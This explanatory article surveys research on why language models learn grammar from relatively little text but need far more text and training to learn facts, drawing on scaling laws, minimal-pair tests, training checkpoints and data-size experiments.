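# Why language models master grammar before facts: what scale, compute and data add

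## How language models are trained, and how grammar and facts are tested

A language model is a computer program that calculates which words are likely to come next in a passage. It can write an essay or answer a question by adding one likely word after another. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. These models wrote reliably grammatical sentences years before they became reliable on facts, and even the strongest still get facts wrong in perfect English. Researchers have traced this gap to the way models learn, and have measured how much more text and how much larger a model it takes to learn facts than to learn grammar.

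When asked what the Ghost of Christmas Present sprinkles from his torch in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, T5, a model built at Google, answered "confetti". *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) lists this as an error, because the ghost sprinkles warmth. "The ghost sprinkles confetti from his torch" is still a grammatical sentence. "Sprinkles" calls for a noun, preferably one for something light and loose that a hand could scatter, and confetti also suits a festive ghost.

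### Predicting the next token

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *Language Model Behavior*, Chang and Bergen (2023) give the example "This is preposterous!", which might become six tokens: "this", "is", "prepo", "ster", "ous" and the exclamation mark. A model's vocabulary typically holds between 30,000 and 250,000 tokens, and at each point in a text the model gives each one a probability of coming next.

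Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, of which large models have many billions. The parameters start out random. During training, the model processes a stretch of real text, and at each position an algorithm called gradient descent compares the model's probabilities with the token that follows. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. This repeats over billions or trillions of tokens. Nobody labels the verbs or marks which statements are true. T5 is a slight variant, trained first to fill gaps cut out of a text and then to answer questions. Chatbot developers also add further stages of training, but next-token prediction remains the foundation.

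Training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For each parameter, processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

### Loss, and what an average hides

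Training lowers a quantity called loss, which is higher when the model gives the true next token a lower probability. The loss on a single token is the negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose the text reads "Dante was born in Florence", and after the first four words the model gives "Florence" a probability of 0.25. The loss on that token is −ln 0.25, or 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms; in base 2 the same loss is 2 bits). If further training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69 nats, and at a probability of 1 it would be zero.

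If the text had read "Dante was born in Rome", and the model had given "Rome" a probability of 0.01, the loss would have been 4.6 nats, and gradient descent would have made "Rome" more probable. Loss measures how well the model predicts the text, which may be wrong. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) write in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* that the training objective contains "no reference to the underlying factual correctness" of what a model writes.

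Average loss falls very regularly as models grow. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens and found that, when text was plentiful, each doubling of the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. They also concluded that developers with more compute should use most of it to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, the model should be 5.5 times as large but trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers did train very large models on comparatively little text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and each was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

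Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice. They trained over 400 models and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Much of the disagreement came from a technical setting: Kaplan's team had used one schedule of step sizes for every run, whatever its length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. Hoffmann's team summed up their own runs in a formula that has since become standard:

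$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here *L* is the average loss per token, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would incur, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will write next. The second term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. *A* and *B* set the size of these two terms, and the exponents *a* and *b* set how fast they shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

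The constants first published were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph, refitted the curve and showed that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. With these values, doubling the number of parameters cuts the second term by about a fifth, and compute is best used by training on around 20 tokens per parameter.

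Hoffmann's team tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on more than four times as much text with roughly the same compute. The table shows the refitted formula's results for both models, along with their scores on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions that the models answered without access to documents.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Penalty for size | Penalty for text | Predicted loss | TriviaQA |
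|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 | 52.8% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 | 67.0% |

A drop in loss of little more than 1% accompanied a 14-point gain on quiz questions. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%, but Chinchilla scored lower in college mathematics (32% against 37%) and the two models tied in machine learning. Some of these differences may be noise, and the models also differed slightly in training method. Still, the formula describes only average loss, so it could not have predicted a large gain in trivia and none in machine learning.

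A model's average loss doesn't show which tokens it has become better at predicting. Suppose that twenty tokens in a thousand depend on knowing a particular fact. If the loss on those twenty falls by one nat each and the rest stay the same, the average falls by 0.02 nats. It falls by the same amount if the loss on every token falls by 0.02 nats. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that a smooth loss curve might conceal qualitative changes in what models can do. In *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the loss on factual tokens separately and found that it falls at smaller model sizes for common facts than for rare ones.

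### Minimal pairs

To see grammar separately, researchers use minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one place, one of them grammatical and the other not. The best-known collection is the one that Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, generated from templates written by linguists. It has 67,000 pairs, a thousand for each of 67 contrasts in English. One pair reads:

- These casseroles disgust Kayla.
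- These casseroles disgusts Kayla.

The tester runs both sentences through the model and, for each, multiplies the probabilities of its successive tokens. The model gets the pair right if the grammatical sentence is more probable. Guessing would score 50%. The model doesn't have to state which sentence is grammatical, so the test works even on a model that cannot follow instructions, including one saved halfway through training.

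The pairing matters because a sentence can be improbable for reasons other than bad grammar. It may be long, contain rare words, or describe something odd, like "Sam ran around some glaciers", which BLiMP's templates produced. Both sentences in a pair share these features, so the difference in their probabilities reflects the grammar. However, *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises the template-built sentences for low structural diversity and implausible meanings, so a high score is evidence about a fairly narrow range of sentence structures.

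In 2019 the best model tested was OpenAI's GPT-2, which scored 81.5%, compared with 88.6% for individual people. A model that only counted short word sequences scored 61.2%, so local word frequencies alone are not enough to do well. GPT-2 was nearly perfect at matching "themselves" to "many girls", but scored only 70.6% at ruling out questions like "Which is John fixing bikes?"

The same team also retrained an older type of neural network on different amounts of Wikipedia text, from 125,000 tokens upwards. Prediction improved steadily with more text. Accuracy on pronouns like "themselves" rose by about six points with each doubling of the text, while accuracy on the ill-formed questions rose by less than half a point. Model size made little difference. Four versions of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, scored within about a point of their average.

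### Closed-book questions

The first tests of factual knowledge asked models to fill gaps in sentences. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) turned facts from databases into statements such as "Dante was born in ___" and counted a fact as known if the model could fill the gap. They checked how highly the model ranked the right word among some 21,000 candidates. They noted that a different wording sometimes gave a better result, so the test sets a lower bound on what a model has stored.

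Roberts and colleagues then turned to ordinary questions, such as the one about the ghost's torch. They named their method closed-book question answering, after exams that students take without notes. The model gets only the question, with no search engine or encyclopedia article, so any correct answer has to come from its parameters. On TriviaQA, the smallest T5 they tested, with 220 million parameters, scored 29.1%, and the largest, with 11 billion, scored 50.1%. Size clearly mattered more here than it had for GPT-2's grammar.

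Factual answers are harder to mark than minimal pairs. Roberts and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected text, ignoring minor differences such as capitalization and punctuation. T5 was marked wrong for naming an actress "Katherine Kiernan Maria Mulgrew" because the answer key had "Kate Mulgrew". When the researchers read 150 answers that the software had marked wrong, they judged only 62% to be real errors. Correcting for this, and dropping questions that couldn't be answered without knowing the date or the article they referred to, raised the model's score from the mid-thirties to 57.8%.

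Grammar scores and fact scores cannot be compared directly, because guessing affects them differently. A model choosing between two sentences gets half of them right by guessing, whereas a model that has to produce a name without any options gets almost none. GPT-2's 81.5% on BLiMP and T5's 50.1% on TriviaQA therefore do not show that grammar is easier than facts. Researchers can compare how each score changes as they change the model or its training text.

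Two papers give some evidence that closed-book questions measure stored facts rather than general skill with language. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 34.7% on Petroni's gap-filling test after training on ordinary text and 3.9% after training on an anonymized version. *NanoKnow* (2026) tests small models whose training text can be inspected. Putting a passage containing the answer before the question sharply raised every model's accuracy, with proportionally larger gains for the smaller models, which could find answers in the passage that they had not retained from training.

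### Formal and functional competence

Much of this research now uses terms from Mahowald and colleagues, who distinguish formal from functional competence. Formal competence is command of a language's rules and patterns. It includes making the verb agree with "dogs" rather than the nearer "bedroom" in "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", and handling unusual patterns such as "a beautiful five days in New York", where English allows "a" before a plural. Functional competence is the ability to use language to think and to deal with the world. It includes reasoning, factual and everyday knowledge, keeping track of a situation as a story unfolds, and working out what other people mean.

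Knowledge of word meaning is partly formal and partly functional. Knowing which words can fill which slot, for example that confetti can be sprinkled, counts as formal, while knowing what Dickens's ghost sprinkled is functional.

Evidence from the human brain supports separating language ability from knowledge and reasoning. People with severe aphasia may lose nearly all their language and still play chess or do arithmetic, and people with semantic dementia can go on speaking after they lose the knowledge that pumpkins are orange. This doesn't prove that neural networks separate them too, and *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) treats that as an open question to be settled by looking inside the models. Still, the distinction helps prevent two mistaken inferences that Mahowald and colleagues describe: that a fluent model must be knowledgeable,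 and that a model that gets facts wrong must have a poor grasp of language.

They judged functional competence "patchy" partly because of arithmetic failures by GPT-3 and GPT-4, and those examples are now badly out of date. Reasoning and factual recall also need not improve together. A model can work out a sum that wasn't in its training text, but it can't deduce an obscure person's birthday if the text never mentioned it.

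## One training run from first step to last: the Pythia and OLMo models

Most developers release a language model only once it is finished. The non-profit research group EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI have also published checkpoints, copies of their models saved partway through training. EleutherAI's Pythia is a family of models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, each trained on about 300 billion tokens and saved 154 times along the way. The Allen Institute's OLMo models are more recent and trained on far more text. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens. Researchers can download the checkpoints, give each one the same test, and see when in training the score rises.

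In the training runs that researchers have followed, models progress in much the same order, from random tokens to common words, then plausible short phrases, then grammatical sentences. Accuracy on facts generally rises later and more slowly.

### From random tokens to sentences

In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained five models from scratch, each about the size of the smallest GPT-2, and recorded text the models generated during training. The table shows sample continuations of "This is".

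| Training tokens | Continuation of "This is" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 469 gush liqueur Defense trophies Jakarta Sale Berlin … |
| 3.3 million | (a long row of commas) |
| 33 million | a few of the first of the same of the world's the most … |
| 330 million | a great way to make a difference in your life. |
| 3.3 billion | a very important part of the process of getting your business off the ground. |
| 33 billion | a great opportunity to own a beautiful home in … North Vancouver. |

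After 3.3 million tokens of training, 99.8% of the models' output was "the", commas or full stops. At 33 million, 86.5% of their completions contained the phrase "of the first". By 330 million they generally wrote coherent sentences, though about one completion in nine still repeated a three-word phrase at least three times. That rate had halved by the end of training.

The last three samples are all grammatical. Over the final hundredfold increase in text, the completions mainly became more specific. "A great way to make a difference in your life" could describe almost anything, while the North Vancouver sentence clearly belongs in a property listing. But the home it describes doesn't exist, and the sentence doesn't show whether the model could name the country North Vancouver is in.

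### Word frequencies, then word pairs

The row of commas appears because a model that has not yet learned to use context can still lower its loss by giving each token a probability that matches how often it occurs. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, tested whether models pass through such a stage. They compared the models' predictions with two statistics from the training text. The first was how often each word occurs regardless of context, and the second was how often it occurs given only its immediate neighbour, so that "York" is likely after "New".

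To measure how far the model was from each table, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w)\,\log_2 \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

Here *P(w)* is the probability of the word *w* in the table, and *Q(w)* is the probability the model gives it. The divergence is zero when the two are equal for every word and grows as they differ more.

In all four types of network that Chang and Bergen trained, the predictions first approached the single-word frequencies and then moved away from them. The predictions kept approaching the word-pair frequencies for a while longer before moving away from those too.

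Some predictions got worse before they got better. An untrained model spreads its probability evenly over its vocabulary, which in this experiment gave each token a chance of about 1 in 30,000. "Lollipop" appears less often than that in ordinary text. As the model learned word frequencies, it lowered the probability of "lollipop", even in sentences where it was the right word.

Two of the four networks were Transformers, the type behind GPT-2 and most current language models. At the start of training, nothing in a Transformer favours neighbouring words over distant ones. The word-pair stage therefore probably comes from the task of predicting text rather than the network's design. Word frequency accounted for more than 90% of the variation in when a model learned each of 611 words from a checklist of children's vocabulary. "The", "and" and "he" were among the first words all four models learned,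 and "giraffe", "popsicle" and "zebra" were among the last.

Chang, Tu and Bergen later extended the comparison to sequences of up to five words. Their models' predictions came closest to single-word frequencies at about 33 million tokens, then to the frequencies of two-, three-, four- and five-word sequences in turn. Frequent tokens were also less likely to be "forgotten", meaning their loss was less likely to rise again later in training. The loss on any particular token rose and fell in much the same way in all five runs, although each run started from different random parameters and used the text in a different order.

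Models learn grammar in a similarly fixed order. Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021), in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, tracked accuracy on the 67 contrasts in BLiMP. At the same level of overall performance, models of different sizes, trained on different text, did well on the same contrasts and poorly on the same others. Early in training, their successes and failures resembled those of a model that uses the preceding words but ignores their order. Later they were closer to those of a model based on word pairs, and then the resemblance to any such simple model weakened.

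However, a model early in training can score well on part of BLiMP without having learned the rule that the pairs are meant to test. Choshen and colleagues found that using single-word frequencies alone gets seven of the 67 contrasts entirely right and eight entirely wrong. In one contrast, always preferring "he" or "she" to "himself" or "herself" gives a perfect score. On a few contrasts like this one, the models started with high accuracy and then got worse as they moved beyond simple frequencies.

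### Word forms and word meanings

*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares how models learn word forms with how they learn word meanings. The researchers tested Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at 27 checkpoints each, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3.

To test word forms, they wrote the beginning of a sentence and two possible endings. After "I love", for example, they compared the probability of "books." with that of "book." The full stop matters because "I love book" could otherwise be the start of "I love book clubs".

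In Pythia, the probability of the correct forms stayed roughly flat for about the first 100 million tokens of training, then climbed and levelled off between 1 billion and 10 billion. The climb began at about the same point in the smallest model as in the largest, which has more than 100 times as many parameters. After the probabilities levelled off, the models gave the correct form 30 to 35 times the probability of the incorrect one. OLMo 3 reached a similar ratio but levelled off later, between 10 billion and 100 billion tokens. The tests don't show when its climb began, because the first checkpoint tested after the untrained model comes at 1,000 steps, or about 4 billion tokens.

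To track word meanings, the researchers looked at embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. An embedding can be pictured as an arrow, and the arrows for words with similar meanings tend to point in similar directions. At each checkpoint the researchers measured how closely each word's arrow lined up with its direction at the end of training. Pythia's embeddings began turning towards their final directions well after 1 billion tokens and settled only after 100 billion. OLMo 3's settled at around 2 trillion.

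The results for word forms come from only 32 handwritten pairs, which the researchers don't present as a comprehensive test. With so few pairs, one odd result can shift the average. The Pythia models preferred "This book is my" to "This book is mine", perhaps because "is my" is common. The version with 6.9 billion parameters also preferred "Smiles indicate happy" to "Smiles indicate happiness", although the versions with 410 million and 1 billion parameters chose correctly.

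The evidence on word meanings is weaker. The measure compares each embedding with its own final state, so it always reaches a perfect score at the last checkpoint, however good or bad the model is. Developers also shrink the parameter updates as training goes on, which would make the embeddings change more slowly in any case.

The timing is another reason for doubt, because it suggests that the measure may reflect the training schedule as much as the learning of meaning. Pythia's embeddings settled about a third of the way through its 300 billion tokens, and OLMo 3's settled about a third of the way through its 5.9 trillion. If learning what words mean took a fixed amount of text, OLMo 3's embeddings should also have settled after about 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the way through.

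### Grammar and facts in the same run

Larger tests support the timing for grammar. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) tested eight Pythia models at 34 checkpoints on BLiMP and on SyntaxGym, another collection of grammar tests. Scores levelled off at around 4 billion tokens, little more than 1% of the way through training. The models did better than chance even before training, so part of the final score did not come from learning.

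AlKhamissi and colleagues also gave the same models six tests of functional competence, covering knowledge and reasoning. Scores on these tests started to rise later and kept rising for the rest of training. The three smallest models never scored above chance on many of the tests, so the researchers left them out of this part of the analysis.

Another ability appears at about the time grammar levels off. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes an experiment in which, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, models became much better at using earlier parts of a passage to predict later parts. The change coincided with the formation of induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. With these, a model can repeat a name from earlier in the passage without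 having stored any facts about that person.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026), in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, found a similar split between grammar and other abilities in OLMo 2, at ten checkpoints between 1 billion and about 4 trillion tokens. They tested grammar with minimal pairs and by having each checkpoint continue openings such as "Alice was" and "Once upon". A second model, trained to recognise acceptable English, scored the continuations. Both grammar scores improved over the same stretch of training, while scores on school science questions, arithmetic word problems and everyday reasoning changed differently.

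Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier also made minimal pairs from arithmetic equations, such as "36 × 41 = 1476" and "36 × 41 = 1486". Accuracy on these didn't follow the grammar scores either. Since the arithmetic pairs had the same format and scoring as the grammar pairs, the test method alone can't explain why grammar develops differently.

These results don't show exactly when models learn facts, because the tests mix facts with reasoning. One of them asks what a woman who sits down at a piano will do next, which depends more on common sense than on factual knowledge. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested facts more directly in *Probing Across Time*. They retrained RoBERTa, a model with 125 million parameters that learns by filling gaps in text, and saved about 62 checkpoints. They gave each checkpoint grammar tests and gap-filling questions about facts, such as "Humphrey Cobb was a ___ and novelist",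 where the answer is "screenwriter".

One set of grammar tests checked whether a simple program could read parts of speech and sentence structure from the model's internal activity. Scores on these tests made 97% of their total improvement within the first 20% of training. BLiMP, another grammar test, took 36% of training to reach the same point. Most tests of facts and common sense took more than half of the run to reach 97% of their best score.

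These percentages are relative to each test's best score, so they measure how quickly the score approached its peak, not how high the peak was. The model hardly learned some facts, including a set about people's lives.

Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020), however, tracked a similar model, ALBERT, and found that its factual accuracy did not generally improve as training went on. Liu and colleagues think the results differ because the studies used different questions. The earlier study used part of a single collection of facts, and accuracy on that collection also levelled off quickly in Liu and colleagues' run. Their model therefore learned facts late for most of the collections they tested, but not all.

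Liu and colleagues also trained three models on equal amounts of text, one on Wikipedia, one on news and one on stories. All three learned grammar before facts, but the choice of text affected factual scores more than scores on any other kind of test. The model trained on stories gained facts very slowly, partly because the questions came from Wikipedia and stories may seldom mention the answers. Tripling the amount of Wikipedia text made little difference, even to the factual scores. Adding news and stories to the Wikipedia text raised scores on every kind of test.

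### How a single fact is gained and lost

A rising score shows that a model is getting more facts right, but not what happens to any one fact between mentions. To find out, Chang, Park and colleagues inserted invented facts into the training of the original OLMo models (*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, 2024). They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about things that don't exist, so the models could not have seen them before. One passage described "the fortieth government of Mars" and the reforms carried out under its leader, Zorgon.

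The researchers resumed training the 7-billion-parameter model from a checkpoint saved after 500 billion tokens. Every 100 steps they replaced a little of the ordinary text with the invented passages, until the model had processed each passage ten times. Then they continued with ordinary text alone. Throughout, they measured the probability the model assigned to key phrases, such as "Zorgon's leadership" at the end of a sentence about political reform. They tested each fact in its original wording, in a paraphrase, and in sentences that required the model to combine information from different parts of the passage.

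Each exposure raised the probability within a few steps. The gain was largest for the original wording and smallest for the sentences that combined information. As training moved on to other text, the probability fell, but not all the way back. The next exposure therefore started from a slightly higher level, and the model learned the fact gradually over many exposures.

The losses followed a regular curve. If *R(t)* is the share of the total gain that remains *t* steps after the peak that follows the last exposure, then

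$$R(t_1) - R(t_2) \approx a \log\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

The constant *a* sets the speed of forgetting and was about 0.25 for passages repeated word for word. Base-10 logarithms fit the gains still present a thousand steps later, so every tenfold increase in the number of steps removes another quarter of the original gain. If the whole gain remains after one step, half remains after 100 steps, a quarter after 1,000 and none after 10,000. Each step covers about 4 million tokens, so 10,000 steps is about 40 billion tokens.

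A model would never learn a fact that appears less often than this, however long training continued. Chang, Park and colleagues call the longest gap between appearances that still allows learning the "learnability threshold", and suggest that it explains why models fail to learn obscure facts.

The threshold is a hypothesis, and the 40 billion tokens are only a rough illustration of it. The researchers followed the model for about 2,000 steps, so they extrapolated the point at which nothing remains. They add that the threshold probably depends on how many related facts the text contains. Kendiukhov reports that models absorb new facts more efficiently when the facts connect to something already learned, so a model may forget the government of Mars faster than a new fact about France. A higher probability also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because a phrase can become a hundred times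 more likely and still be less likely than a more common one.

Rewording the passages at each exposure produced smaller immediate gains than repeating them exactly, but slower forgetting, and by the end of the experiment the two methods had produced similar overall gains. When the researchers cut the number of passages processed at each step from 2,048 to 128, each exposure had a larger effect, but the model forgot much faster. The estimated number of tokens before a gain disappeared fell by a factor of dozens.

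The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter one, but a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one trained on 170 billion. The exception was the earliest checkpoint of the smaller model, whose gains were unstable, so a model may need a certain amount of training before it begins to retain facts. Experiments with invented biographies also show this kind of delay.

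More training text therefore doesn't seem to make a model learn a fact faster. Chang, Park and colleagues suggest that it helps because the model encounters more facts, and encounters them often enough to retain them. Grammar doesn't depend on more text in the same way, because every batch of ordinary English contains verbs that agree with their subjects, while a model may go thousands of steps without a mention of Humphrey Cobb.

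## Grammar from millions of words, knowledge from billions: the MiniBERTa experiment

When a checkpoint from partway through training scores badly, the cause may be too little text or unfinished training. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) separated these two causes by comparing finished models, each trained on a different amount of text. Training on 10 million to 100 million words, roughly what a child hears while learning to speak, was enough for most of the grammar tested, but common sense and factual knowledge took far more.

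### The models and the tests

Twelve of the models, called MiniBERTas, share the design of the gap-filling model RoBERTa. Each was trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words, randomly sampled from Wikipedia and books from the self-publishing site Smashwords in a three-to-one ratio. The developers trained 25 models for each of the three smaller amounts and 10 for 1 billion words, using different settings each time. They stopped training each model when its predictions on unseen text stopped improving, then kept the three best for each amount. The thirteenth model was the original RoBERTa, trained on about 30 billion words.

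The models trained on 1 million words are smaller than the others, which all have 125 million parameters. Model size therefore can't explain the differences in scores among models trained on 10 million words or more. The last step, from 1 billion to 30 billion words, is harder to interpret because RoBERTa's text also included news and web pages, and Liu and colleagues found that the kind of text affects factual scores more than grammar scores.

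Like Liu and colleagues, the researchers used probing, which means training a small separate program to predict labels from each model's internal activity. Some labels were syntactic, and others concerned meaning, such as who did what to whom. The Winograd task required common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" could grammatically refer to either the trophy or the suitcase. Because the program might learn some of these tasks by itself, the researchers also ran it on models with random parameters and looked for improvement over that baseline.

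A second form of probing measured how hard the program had to work to extract the labels. It gave much the same picture.

The researchers also tested the models on BLiMP, the collection of minimal pairs. RoBERTa doesn't predict text from left to right, so they hid each token of a sentence in turn, recorded the probability the model gave to the true token, and combined the results into a score for the sentence. Finally, they trained each model further on five language-understanding tasks, including answering yes-or-no questions about a passage and choosing the more likely cause of an event.

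In the version of the paper published in 2021, Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores on each test:

$$P(n) = P_\infty - (P_\infty - P_0)\,e^{-\alpha n^{\beta}}$$

Here *n* is the number of training words, *P₀* is the score with no training, and *P∞* is the score the curve would approach with unlimited text. The constants *α* and *β* set how early and how steeply the score rises. On a graph where each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the number of words by ten, the curve is steepest when 63% of the total gain is complete. If a score rises fastest at 1 billion words, over a third of the gain comes after that point.

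### Grammar levels off before facts do

For syntactic labels, about 90% of the improvement came within the first 10 million words. Labels for meaning took a little longer and were still improving slightly after 100 million. The Winograd score hardly moved until 1 billion words, then rose between 1 billion and 30 billion. That result is less certain than the others because the Winograd set is small and its scores are noisy.

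On BLiMP, the best model trained on 100 million words scored 79.7%, within 9 points of what individual people score. RoBERTa, trained on 300 times as much text, scored only 6 points higher than that model.

BLiMP scores levelled off later than the probing scores. The 10-million-word models averaged 72%, where guessing would give 50%, so they achieved about 62% of RoBERTa's gain over guessing. The 1-billion-word models achieved about 90% of it. This may be partly because probing shows only that a model holds some information about a sentence, whereas a good BLiMP score requires that information to affect the model's predictions. Ten million words are enough for a model to represent most of the syntax tested, but not to choose the right sentence as reliably as RoBERTa does.

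The first version of the paper, from 2020, did not directly test factual knowledge. Its late-rising scores came from the Winograd task and the language-understanding tasks, which mix common sense, reasoning and task-specific skill, so they couldn't show that facts in particular need more text. The 2021 version added the gap-filling test from Petroni and colleagues, with more than 50,000 statements.

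Most of the factual scores rose fastest after 100 million words, so less than 63% of their eventual gain came by then. The overall factual score began to rise more slowly between 1 billion and 30 billion words, but many of the individual scores showed no clear sign of levelling off. Accuracy on everyday knowledge, such as what people use an object for, rose by more than five percentage points over that range.

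The simplest explanation is that most of the facts never appeared in the smaller training sets. A sample of 10 million words covers less than 1% of Wikipedia.

Most of the language-understanding tasks improved fastest above 1 billion words, and only one showed signs of levelling off by 30 billion. Greater factual knowledge may explain some of this improvement, but probably not all, since the factual scores were already slowing. Zhang and colleagues also cite a conflicting result from the T5 experiments, in which models did about as well on such tasks with 500 million tokens of text as with 34 billion. The T5 models had about twice as many parameters and trained for the same number of steps regardless of the amount of text, so whether these tasks need billions of words may depend partly on the training method.

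### Which constructions take longest

BLiMP's overall score hides large differences between constructions. The table shows, in per cent, the average score for each group of three MiniBERTas and the scores of RoBERTa and individual people.

| Construction | 1 million words | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion | RoBERTa, 30 billion | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of BLiMP | 59 | 72 | 78 | 82 | 85 | 89 |
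| Determiner and noun ("these books") | 61 | 91 | 94 | 96 | 97 | 92 |
| Subject and verb ("the dogs bark") | 53 | 78 | 84 | 90 | 92 | 91 |
| Filler-gap dependencies | 61 | 67 | 77 | 83 | 90 | 87 |
| Island effects | 49 | 51 | 62 | 67 | 81 | 85 |
| Quantifiers | 66 | 61 | 62 | 67 | 70 | 87 |

In a filler-gap dependency, a word or phrase fills a gap later in the sentence. In "Which cake did the boy say his sister ate?", "which cake" is the object of "ate", seven words later. Island effects limit where such gaps can occur, ruling out questions like "Which is John fixing bikes?"

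Zhang and colleagues report that almost all of the improvement in agreement came between 1 million and 10 million words of training data. This is true of determiner-noun agreement, but subject-verb agreement gained another 14 points after 10 million words. They also report that 90% of the improvement in filler-gap dependencies and island effects came between 1 million and 100 million words. Their own scores suggest it came later, at least for island effects, which gained 13 points up to 100 million words and another 19 by 30 billion.

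Other models also score lower on similar constructions. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) collected BLiMP scores from 25 papers. The median score was above 85% for every kind of agreement and below 75% for islands, quantifiers and several other constructions that depend partly on meaning.

Zhang and colleagues explain the order by frequency and distance. Many sentences contain several examples of agreement, often between neighbouring words. Questions with distant gaps are rarer and require the model to connect words that are far apart. Distance also makes agreement harder. In Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, a small GPT-2 trained on 100 million tokens scored 90% on one test of ordinary subject–verb agreement, but 63% when a clause containing another noun separated the subject from the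 verb.

Renduchintala and Bhatia then tested the effect of frequency directly. They took the nine BLiMP tests on which their GPT-2 did worse than guessing. For each test, they replaced 1% of the training text with passages written by another language model and trained a new model on the result. The passages included about 3,000 sentences of the relevant type. Scores rose on eight of the nine tests. The same amount of machine-written text without the target sentences didn't produce these gains.

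One of the nine tests contrasts grammatical sentences like "It's herself that Ann criticised" with ungrammatical ones like "It's herself that criticised Ann". The score rose from 37% to 79%, and about 30 examples were enough to reach 72%. Llama-3, with 70 billion parameters and over 15 trillion training tokens, scored only 50%, so for this construction a few relevant sentences helped more than a vast amount of ordinary text.

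The exception was a test with sentences like "The girls who admired Tom hurt themselves", where the model must connect "themselves" to "girls" rather than the nearby "Tom". Extra examples didn't help, perhaps because "themselves" is so far from "girls". Scores on two other tests improved but stayed below 50%. The added sentences also followed the same templates as the grammatical sentences in BLiMP, so even the successful models could have learned to favour a particular pattern of words without learning the rule behind it.

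Zhang and colleagues suggest that quantifiers, such as "every", "more than" and "at least", depend on subtle points of meaning and use. For example, "Nobody ate more than two cookies" is fine, but "Nobody ate at least two cookies" is odd. However, Renduchintala and Bhatia's GPT-2 scored 82% and 96% on the two tests of this contrast, and 98% on a third quantifier test. It scored only 23% on the fourth, where it had to prefer sentences like "Every student was there studying" to "There was every student studying". The grammatical sentence is unusual, while the ungrammatical one opens with the very common "There was". In this model at least, the low overall quantifier score comes mostly from this one test.

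### Doubts about the grammar scores

A model that gets a minimal pair right might still treat the worse sentence as acceptable. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024) argue in *Language in vivo vs. in silico* that probabilities are numbers that researchers interpret as judgements of grammar, not judgements themselves.

They instead asked the 2023 versions of three chatbots, Google's Bard, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, directly whether sentences were grammatically correct. Each chatbot judged 40 sentences ten times, and the researchers compared the answers with those of 80 people. ChatGPT-4 was right 80% of the time and people 76%, but its advantage came entirely from the grammatical sentences, where it scored 93.5%. The other two chatbots did no better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. ChatGPT-4 was also more likely than people to change its answer when given the same sentence again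 (12.5% against 9.6%).

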